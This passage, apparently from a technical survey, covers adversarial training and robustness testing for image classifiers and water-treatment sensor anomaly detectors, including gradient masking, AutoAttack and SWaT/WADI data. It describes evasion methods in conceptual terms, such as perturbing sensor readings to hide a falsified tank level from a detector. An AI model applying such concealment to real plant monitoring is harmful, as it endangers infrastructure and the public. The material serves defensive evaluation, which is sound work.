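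Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced this collapse even in a small network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the model to perturbations throughout the set, while plain FGSM uses only the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations into the corners, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD). They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start,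 when both stopped at their best epoch.

A random start also has limits. In the same study, it prevented collapse up to ε = 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in a longer run it only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. In this account, the model learns to recognise the attack's pattern instead of the object in the picture. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) traces the problem to inputs that the model classifies with low confidence. Doubling the perturbation budget for the least confident quarter of each batch made training prone to collapse, but doubling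 it for the most confident quarter did not.

### Detecting and preventing the collapse

Wong and colleagues check for a collapse by running 5-step PGD on one training batch after every epoch. But a short attack can miss a collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy against a 3-step attack rose to 86% while 10-step PGD broke the model. A defender should use at least ten steps for this check.

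The simplest remedy is to keep the last model from before the collapse, but that model may be only partly trained. In Wong and colleagues' tests, stopping plain FGSM training early gave 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead proposes switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. The model recovered each time, even without random starts.

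Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient cosine to the loss. It prevented collapse even at ε = 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same networks, schedules and data, with three runs each. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation across runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

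| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Seconds | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 7,027 | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 28,573 |
| LIET (removes label information from the attack) | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 2,605 | 19.9 ± 0.1 | 11,463 |
| N-FGSM (wider random start) | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 1,941 | 18.8 ± 0.1 | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 5,612 | 17.9 ± 0.2 | 35,944 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 1,902 | 16.3 ± 0.7 | 8,129 |
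| ELLE (penalises a curved loss) | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 2,943 | 18.8 ± 0.2 | 19,270 |

The best single-step methods came within about half a percentage point of PGD in less than half the time, but single-step methods varied much more in reliability. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 varied very widely across three runs, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. GradAlign took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet. Success on one dataset is also weak evidence that a fast method will work on another. NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where LIET reached 26.6%.

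The newest remedy in this group keeps a running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* measures accuracy under PGD after each epoch. If accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the weights with their average and continues training. The underlying single-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four with it, and its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. A run took about an hour, roughly half as long as PGD training.

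With only four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%, according to the paper's calculation. The rule is sensitive to its threshold. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 triggered the reset an epoch too late, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. The rule also fails for plain FGSM, whose average weights lose their robustness too.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* gives low-confidence inputs smaller perturbation budgets, down to 4/255, and high-confidence inputs larger ones, up to 12/255. It outperformed competing methods under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.1%, slightly below the 48.9% of an earlier single-step method, so its advantage may be specific to PGD.

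### How much clean accuracy the method costs

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy that ordinary training would have given. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, fills in this missing number for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. The study compares each robust model with several ordinary ones:

- **Published results:** the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten on Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark scores. Bunzel computes each figure with and without models that used extra training data.
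- **Same period:** the best ordinary model published by the end of the robust model's year.
- **Same architecture:** an ordinary model with the same network design, or the closest available design.

The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The comparisons with the best and median models include models trained on extra data.

| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
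|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best model reflects both the accuracy lost to adversarial training and the advantages of newer or larger networks. The gap between models with the same architecture, which runs from 3.5 to 17.5 points, is a better measure of the loss from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, a gap of 7.6 points means the average robust model makes about two and a half times as many errors on clean images as its ordinary counterpart. Comparing models from the same period changes little, because the best ordinary models appeared early and remained the most accurate.

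For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same architecture and used a related network instead, called a proxy match. For example, a very large network called WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Another 90 models had exact matches, and two had no match.

At least one CIFAR-100 proxy looks wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% clean accuracy and a stated gap of 20.2 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is the figure Bunzel gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches is therefore more reliable than 17.5, although it comes from only ten models.

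Other problems could hide part of the loss in ordinary accuracy. About a quarter of the CIFAR models robust to ℓ∞ attacks used extra training data, while many of the matched reference models used standard training recipes. The ordinary accuracy scores also come from different papers and code collections, not from a single controlled experiment.

The strongest models lose less clean accuracy. The most robust model in the main CIFAR-10 ranking has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. In other rankings, a few robust models exceed the clean accuracy of their matched reference models, by at most 0.4 points.

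Defenders can recover some clean accuracy by perturbing fewer training inputs. *Soft Adversarial Training Can Retain Natural Accuracy* (Sharma and Narayan, 2022) used verification software to find images for which no allowed perturbation could change the prediction, and left those images clean. This raised a small CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by about 1.5 to 2 points at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. At 10/255, the software could not verify any images, so the method had no effect.

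### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a task similar to the one Tramèr and Boneh used for multiple norms. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong input equals y 95% of the time, and each of d weak inputs equals ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

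If η = 3/√d, adding up the weak inputs gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every input by 2η can change each weak input's average from ηy to −ηy, so the weak inputs indicate the wrong label. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without this attack, as long as 2η is too small to flip that input.

No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. The strong input is wrong in 5% of clean cases, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must usually follow the weak inputs when the two disagree. The attack creates the same disagreement in 95% of cases, but now the weak inputs are wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19%. More data or a larger model cannot raise this limit, because it follows from the task itself.

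The question is whether real tasks are like this one. Several replies suggest that much of the loss on images has other causes:

- **Too little data.** *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proved that adding correctly labelled perturbed examples can raise the clean error of a linear model even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. With few examples, the perturbed ones can pull the fit in the wrong direction elsewhere. Adding unlabelled data, with labels from an ordinary model, removed the problem in the linear case and improved both kinds of accuracy on CIFAR-10.
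- **Models that are too small or generalise poorly.** When Mądry and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network, the clean accuracy lost to PGD training shrank from 13.3 points to 7.9. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes in standard datasets lie further apart than twice the usual budget. An accurate and robust classifier is therefore possible in principle for these images, and they blame current training methods for failing to find it.
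- **The definition of robustness.** The usual definition requires the same answer throughout the perturbation set, even where the correct answer changes. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose comparing the model with the correct label probabilities at the perturbed input instead.

The proof concerns tasks where the attacker can overwhelm useful evidence, and these replies don't refute it. They show that the accuracy loss measured on images doesn't establish such a conflict between accuracy and robustness. VanillaBench measures the size of that loss but not its cause, so it can't settle the question.

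For a plant, the example suggests comparing the shifts a fault causes in sensor readings with the attacker's budget. If the budget for each sensor is three times its noise, an attacker can reverse any shift of up to 1.5 times the noise. A fault that appears only as many such small shifts would be impossible to detect reliably under attack, and training for robustness would make the detector ignore it. A fault that moves one protected sensor a long way creates no such conflict between robustness and accuracy. Some applications may therefore lose little or no performance on clean data, as with one voltage controller whose clean performance did not fall.

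### Why robust models need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an ordinary one of the same simple form. In their main model, each of an example's d features is the label multiplied by a fixed +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4). One training example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with √d.

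The linear attack described earlier shows why. Suppose a classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, each multiplied by its label. With one example, each weight is mostly noise. On a clean test input, this noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the weighted inputs. But an attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where the noise can't cancel and makes the sum larger.

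Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n. The noise falls to about the size of the true signal when n is near √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and about 7 for a single SWaT state with 51 values. These numbers show how the requirement grows in a simplified model and can't be used to decide how many records a defender should collect.

Extra data also helps real networks, as Rice and colleagues showed by adding 500,000 images to the training data. Recent record-holding models go much further and train on large numbers of artificial images from generative models.

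### What scaling can buy

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated how CIFAR-10 robustness grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of artificial images. The researchers found that earlier record holders had divided their computation inefficiently. By balancing it better, they beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. Their best model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above that record.

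Their fitted curves level off at around 90%, and they judged that scaling alone could not practically raise robustness far above their result. From a small test, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some perturbed images no longer clearly show the original object. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the perturbation set rather than the models.

The model with 75.28% robust accuracy in VanillaBench appeared later in 2024. Its method, MeanSparse, filters small variations out of a trained network's internal signals, so the gain did not come from another large increase in scale. The rankings Bunzel used include no models from after 2024.

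Pan and Yao warn that using hundreds of millions of artificial images may make training and test data less distinct and inflate robustness scores. They banned extra data from their own benchmark, where a much smaller network reached 50.5%, 25 points below the record. Model size and training method contribute to that gap as well as data, but it shows that a defender with modest resources should expect to score well below the record.

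### How the costs change for a sensor model

Computation is a much smaller obstacle for most plant and grid models. A SWaT state has 51 values, compared with about 150,000 in a typical ImageNet input, and the networks that process it are usually far smaller. If ordinary training takes five minutes, training with 10-step PGD should take about 55. Long time windows and complicated balance equations increase the training time, but a defender can often still use PGD and has little reason to risk catastrophic overfitting.

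Clean accuracy can matter more for a plant's detector than for a photograph classifier. A detector that makes one decision per second makes 86,400 a day. If adversarial training raises its false-alarm rate by one percentage point, it produces 864 more false alarms each day, unless the plant groups repeated alarms. A defender should measure the lost accuracy as extra false alarms per day and, as VanillaBench does for images, compare the robust detector with an ordinary one of the same design.

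Attack data is the hardest to obtain. SWaT's public records contain hundreds of thousands of seconds of operation but only 36 staged attacks. Perturbing those attacks thousands of times teaches the model to resist disguised versions of them but adds no new kinds of attack. Successive readings are also nearly identical, so a week of logs contains far fewer independent examples than readings.

Normal records are easier to collect than attack records, and both next-state detectors and the second term of TRADES can use them without attack labels. Grid simulators can generate many labelled faults and false-data attacks. A defender with limited time will usually gain more from collecting or simulating different attacks than from making the PGD search faster.

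## Testing whether the trained model resists attack

A defender measures robust accuracy by attacking the trained model and counting the inputs it still gets right. When an attack fails on an input, either no allowed perturbation fools the model or the attack missed one that does. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the measured figure as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is usually impossible to compute exactly.

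Weak attacks have often made poor defences look good. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong, and blamed much of this on the difficulty of testing.

### The test, in order

1. Freeze the whole system: the model's parameters, the scaling of its inputs, any filter in front of it and the alarm threshold behind it. If any of these changes later, repeat the test.
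2. State the perturbation set, what the attacker knows and what counts as a failure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend claims specific enough to check, such as 90% accuracy against a fully informed attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.
3. Measure performance on clean test data.
4. Run PGD against the frozen model, without reusing adversarial examples from training.
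5. Add steps and restarts, and try several step sizes, until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.
6. Add attacks that need no gradients, and examples transferred from substitute models.
7. Design an adaptive attack, which exploits full knowledge of the finished defence.
8. Count an input as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it.
9. Repeat the test at several values of ε, from zero to far above the training budget, and plot accuracy against ε.

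Step 5 matters because robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to how the tester configures and programs the attack (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026).

For step 6, the 2021 review by Li and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of attack that don't use gradients. Score-based attacks use the model's output scores, while decision-based attacks use only the final label, such as "alarm" or "no alarm". A defender, who owns the model, can run both.

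An adaptive attack on the water-plant detector that Jia and colleagues studied would have to account for its alarm rule, which adds up prediction errors over time. Lowering the error at one moment may not prevent an alarm, so the attack should minimise the running total over the whole period it needs to stay hidden.

Step 8 can change the result a lot. Suppose one attack fools a model on test inputs 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on inputs 3 to 7. The model's robust accuracy is 60% against the first attack and 50% against the second. An attacker who can choose between them for each input succeeds on seven inputs, so the correct robust accuracy is 30%.

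A subset of the test set is enough for the curve in step 9. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs its attacks at several budgets on 1,024 images. With about 1,000 independent inputs and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is roughly three percentage points either way. The error is larger for sensor records because neighbouring records are not independent.

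### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to harmful perturbations, although such perturbations still exist. PGD then fails, and the model appears robust.

Enlarging a model's scores can have this effect. Multiplying the weights of the earlier linear classifier by 25, to (50, −25, 12.5), leaves its predicted labels unchanged, and the perturbation (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) still changes the prediction by moving the score from 20 to −6.25. But at a score of 20, the output for the correct label is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic can round it to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero, and a search that starts at the clean input never moves.

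Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of masking in defended models:

- Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. A plant that rounds readings before they reach its detector could mask gradients without meaning to. The tester can run the real operation forward and substitute a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
- Some models add randomness, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way. Averaging the gradient over many runs fixes this.
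- Very long chains of computation can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode. The tester can often rewrite the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the chain.

They also list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the perturbation has no size limit. Such an attacker could replace the input with a genuine example of another class, so a surviving model means a failed search.
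- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per input, finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack much more successful.

These signs can reveal a faulty test, but their absence does not prove that a test is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the five signs as sufficient, because some masked models show none of them. Gonçalves and colleagues combine such checks with a standard set of attacks, which is safer than relying on the checks alone.

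### What re-tests of published defences found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks cut accuracy to between 0 and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the seventh.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on/off values. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. Examples transferred from another model had already reduced that to 67%, the second sign of masking. The re-test reduced it to 30%, well below the 47% of PGD-based adversarial training without the encoding. Adding the encoding had made the model weaker because the attack used in training could not search properly through it.

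The other two defences used adversarial training, and neither masked its gradients. Accuracy stayed at 47% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The other defence generated iterative examples against one model, then trained a second model on those and on single-step examples. Its accuracy was only about 15% at half the perturbation budget, where PGD training scored over 70%. This is further evidence against relying on examples made for a different model.

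By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen of them from three leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one and found that most added no robustness. The original tests often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

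The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Many used ordinary gradient descent on a better loss, aimed at the one or two components that mattered. With some of the original losses, even a perfect search could have ended on an input the model classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, again because the training attack was weak.

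Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not measure how often published defences fail. But it shows that a paper's claim to have used an adaptive attack is, on its own, weak evidence that its defence works. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

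Automation can still provide a minimum standard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, whose settings are the same for every model. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs that survived the ones before:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After each cut it returns to the best perturbation so far.
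- **APGD with a score-ratio loss.** This runs once for each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
- **FAB.** This looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target labels.
- **Square Attack.** This black-box attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries.

The score-ratio loss exists to avoid the rounding problem described above. Let z be the model's raw scores before it converts them to values between 0 and 1. In its basic form, the loss is

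−(z for the correct label − highest z among the wrong labels) / (highest z − third-highest z).

Multiplying every score by 25 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. But the formula needs at least three labels, and the targeted version needs four, so AutoAttack cannot run unchanged on a detector that only separates "normal" from "attack". The tester can instead use the wrong label's raw score minus the correct label's as the loss, which does not flatten out when the model is confident.

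Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of the models, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Four of their results, given as accuracies in per cent, show why AutoAttack needs to combine different attacks.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
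|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Network with very large scores | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

A tester using only cross-entropy loss would have estimated the third network's robustness at almost twice its real value. The gradient-free attack worked best on the digit network, as one might expect given that network's thresholding filters. The digit network masks its gradients slightly but is still highly robust.

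The last model keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny input changes cause large jumps in the model's output and the gradient is of little use. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues later gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. They added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks.

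RobustBench, a public ranking built on AutoAttack, fixes the data, the perturbation budgets and the attack, and its maintainers re-run the test themselves. It excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs during prediction, since standard attacks are unreliable on these. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the ranking shows that figure too. It lists no undefended models for comparison, a gap that Bunzel fills. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

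AutoAttack remains the usual standard, but specialised defences need their own tests. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto gold standard but presents a separate attack for defences that add dummy classes to a model.

### New testing tools in 2026

AutoAttack measures a model's accuracy at a single perturbation budget, ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each input. If the smallest perturbations for five inputs have sizes 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.12, where 0 means that the model was already wrong, robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.03, 40% at 0.06 and 20% at 0.1. One search per input therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget.

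Researchers ran seven minimum-norm attacks against 30 robust image classifiers, testing each classifier on 1,000 images. They used a selection procedure on 17 of the classifiers to choose how to divide a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the attacks, where a query is one forward or backward pass. They used the other 13 classifiers to test whether those choices worked on unfamiliar defences.

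With 12,000 queries, the new attack sets did at least as well as AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because AutoAttack targets one budget and the researchers had to reconstruct its curve from ten points. At the standard budgets alone, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 models under ℓ1, 13 under ℓ2 and 5 under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

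The case for plotting a curve is stronger than that for replacing AutoAttack. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A plant's correct ε is usually uncertain, so a model that leads at one value may be the wrong choice.

The method also saves time on weak candidates. More queries can only lower an estimated curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model. This result holds only for the attacks tested, because a stronger attack might still lower the established model's curve. The pool of attacks also contains only gradient attacks, so it cannot fairly test models that mask their gradients.

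*Auto-ART* checks for masking before the main attacks begin. It measures the average size of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise, and it reports masking if at least two of these give a warning. The full pipeline took 863 seconds on a large network, compared with 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack. It reportedly detected masking in 92% of 12 known cases.

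That detection rate is weak evidence, because the author chose the gradient threshold to reach it on those same 12 cases. The gradient check would also miss a model whose gradients have vanished, because it warns when gradients are large. Among ten RobustBench models, it flagged the fast single-step model of Wong and colleagues. In Croce and Hein's tests, gradient attacks reduced that model's accuracy to about 43%, while Square Attack reduced it only to 53%. Gradient attacks are normally the stronger of the two, so the warning was probably a false alarm. A defender should therefore treat this screening as a reason to run further tests.

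### Adapting the test to sensors

Every attack in the final test, including random searches, should respect the limits in the perturbation set. AutoAttack enforces only a size limit and a valid range. For the junction with three meters, the search can choose δ₂ and δ₃ freely and set δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃, so that each trial keeps the balance. A list of sensors has no two-dimensional layout, so the search should change groups of related channels instead of square patches. A successful perturbation must also preserve the attack's physical effect.

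The large-ε check for masking needs a separate run without these limits. If the attacker can't reach a level sensor that largely determines the model's output, accuracy may stay high at any budget even when the search works properly. When the search can change every channel freely, accuracy should fall to zero, and if it doesn't, the search is missing attacks that exist.

#### Splitting the data

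Like the validation data, the test data must not contain near-copies of the training data. If 80% of one-second readings go into training at random, there is a 96% chance that the training data includes the reading just before or just after a given test reading. A model can then score well by memorizing the training data. Overlapping windows make this worse, since two 60-second windows that start a second apart share 59 readings.

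The defender should split the data into training and test sets by time or by event, keeping all readings from one attack or fault, including a simulated grid fault, in the same set. The sets should be separated by a gap of at least one window length. The defender should also set the scaling and alarm threshold without looking at the test data.

#### Why accuracy misleads

At one reading per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 864 false alarms a day. Reducing that to an average of one a day requires a rate of about 0.0012%.

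Suppose a ten-minute attack takes up 600 of the day's 86,400 readings. The table compares a detector that never raises an alarm with one that catches 90% of attack readings and has a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Attack readings caught | False alarms that day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 of 600 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Working detector | 540 of 600 | 858 | 98.9% |
| Working detector, attack hidden by a perturbation | 0 of 600 | 858 | 98.3% |

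The useless detector has the highest accuracy. A perturbation that hides the entire attack lowers the working detector's accuracy by only 0.6 points, and a paper could easily present that small drop as robustness. At least one water-treatment study reports accuracies that obscure missed attacks in this way.

Counting attack readings can also mislead, because long attacks account for most of them. If a test contains one 30-minute attack and five 2-minute attacks, a detector that catches only the long one finds 75% of the attack readings but only one of the six attacks. The defender should report which attacks the detector caught and how quickly, with and without perturbations.

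The share of attacks detected means little without the false-alarm rate. With one reading per second, a detector that raises alarms at random on 1% of readings has a 99.8% chance of raising at least one during a ten-minute attack. The detection rate and false-alarm rate must be measured at the same threshold. Grouping consecutive alarms into one event also helps, since operators respond to events.

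Small tests leave wide uncertainty. If the test set contains 12 of SWaT's 36 attacks, missing one lowers the detection rate by about eight percentage points. A detector that raises no false alarms in three days of test data could still plausibly average one a day.

#### Controllers

A controller's actions change its later inputs, so the tester has to run whole episodes under attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended control agents against attackers that learn, using 432 combinations of settings for one type of attacker. The most effective settings differed between defences. The full evaluation ran 2,328 attackers of three types against each agent.

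An agent with some catastrophic episodes had a better mean and median result than one with none, so both measures hid important failures. The paper recommends averaging only the worst results, such as the worst 5%. For a voltage controller, that would reveal the few attacks that drive the voltage beyond safe limits.

Testing thousands of attackers takes a lot of computation when each needs a full simulation. *WMAttack* (Guo and Fu, 2026) automates the choice of attack type, budget, steps and restarts within a fixed amount of computation, starting from earlier results on similar tasks. Guo and Fu developed it for agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings.

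### Questions to put to a claim of robustness

- What could the attacker change, by how much, and which physical limits applied?
- Did the researchers generate the attacks against the final model, including its filters and alarm rule?
- Did accuracy stop falling as they added steps and restarts?
- Did they try gradient-free, transferred and adaptive attacks, and count the worst result for each input?
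- Does accuracy fall to zero when the perturbation has no limits?
- Did related readings appear in both the training and test data?
- How many separate attacks did the detector catch, and how many false alarms did it raise per day at the same threshold?
- How did an ordinary model of the same design perform in the same test?

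## Water treatment: training detectors on perturbed sensor data

Most research on protecting detectors in water systems from perturbations uses recordings from SWaT and WADI, two test plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The two studies that describe their defences in the most detail trained models on perturbed readings but did not attack the trained models, so neither measured robust accuracy.

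### What the recordings contain

SWaT's six stages store raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it through fine membranes, destroy leftover chlorine with ultraviolet lamps, remove dissolved impurities by reverse osmosis, and store the product. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) presents data from SWaT's 51 sensors, pumps and valves, recorded once a second for eleven days starting in December 2015. The last four days include 36 attacks, each lasting between a few minutes and an hour. Of these, 26 targeted a single sensor, pump or valve, and only six reached more than one stage. The page for SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* dataset lists 41 attacks, but the SWaT studies whose results are detailed below count 36.

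Several features of the data can distort a test:

- **Start-up.** The plant started empty, and its tanks took five to six hours to fill.
- **Recovery.** In one attack, Goh and colleagues held a level reading at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes with a pump switched off. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that the labels count such recovery periods as normal, so a detector that notices them gets marked down for false alarms.
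- **Drift.** Some chemical sensors behaved differently in the last four days even when nobody was attacking the plant. Zizzo and colleagues left these sensors out. They criticise studies that hide the drift by rescaling the test data with its own statistics, which a working detector would not have in advance.

A comparison of detectors with and without adversarial training is fair only if both use the same sensors, labels and scaling.

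WaDi has more channels than SWaT but fewer attacks. The page for SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* dataset lists 123 sensors and actuators, 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. Later SWaT recordings add little attack data. One from July 2019 contains six attacks, and a 100-hour run of both plants in December 2023 contains none.

### What adversarial training means for each kind of detector

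Many SWaT and WADI detectors learn only from normal records. Some use a forecaster, which predicts the next reading from recent ones, and others use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Both kinds raise an alarm when the network's output differs too much from the actual reading.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, argue that adversarial training does not apply to these detectors, because the defender has no attack records to train on. This is true of the version in which the search disguises an attack and the model learns to recognise it anyway. But a defender can still perturb normal records. For a forecaster f with recent readings x and next reading y, the training objective becomes

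min over θ of the average over normal records of [ max over δ in Δ of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − y‖² ].

Adversarial training limits how far small changes to past readings can shift the forecast. Suppose a detector forecasts a tank level of 520 millimetres and sounds an alarm when the reported level differs by more than 20. An attacker who reports 550 can avoid the alarm by slightly changing other sensors' readings to raise the forecast to 530. If training limits that shift to 5 millimetres, the difference stays at 25 or more and the alarm sounds.

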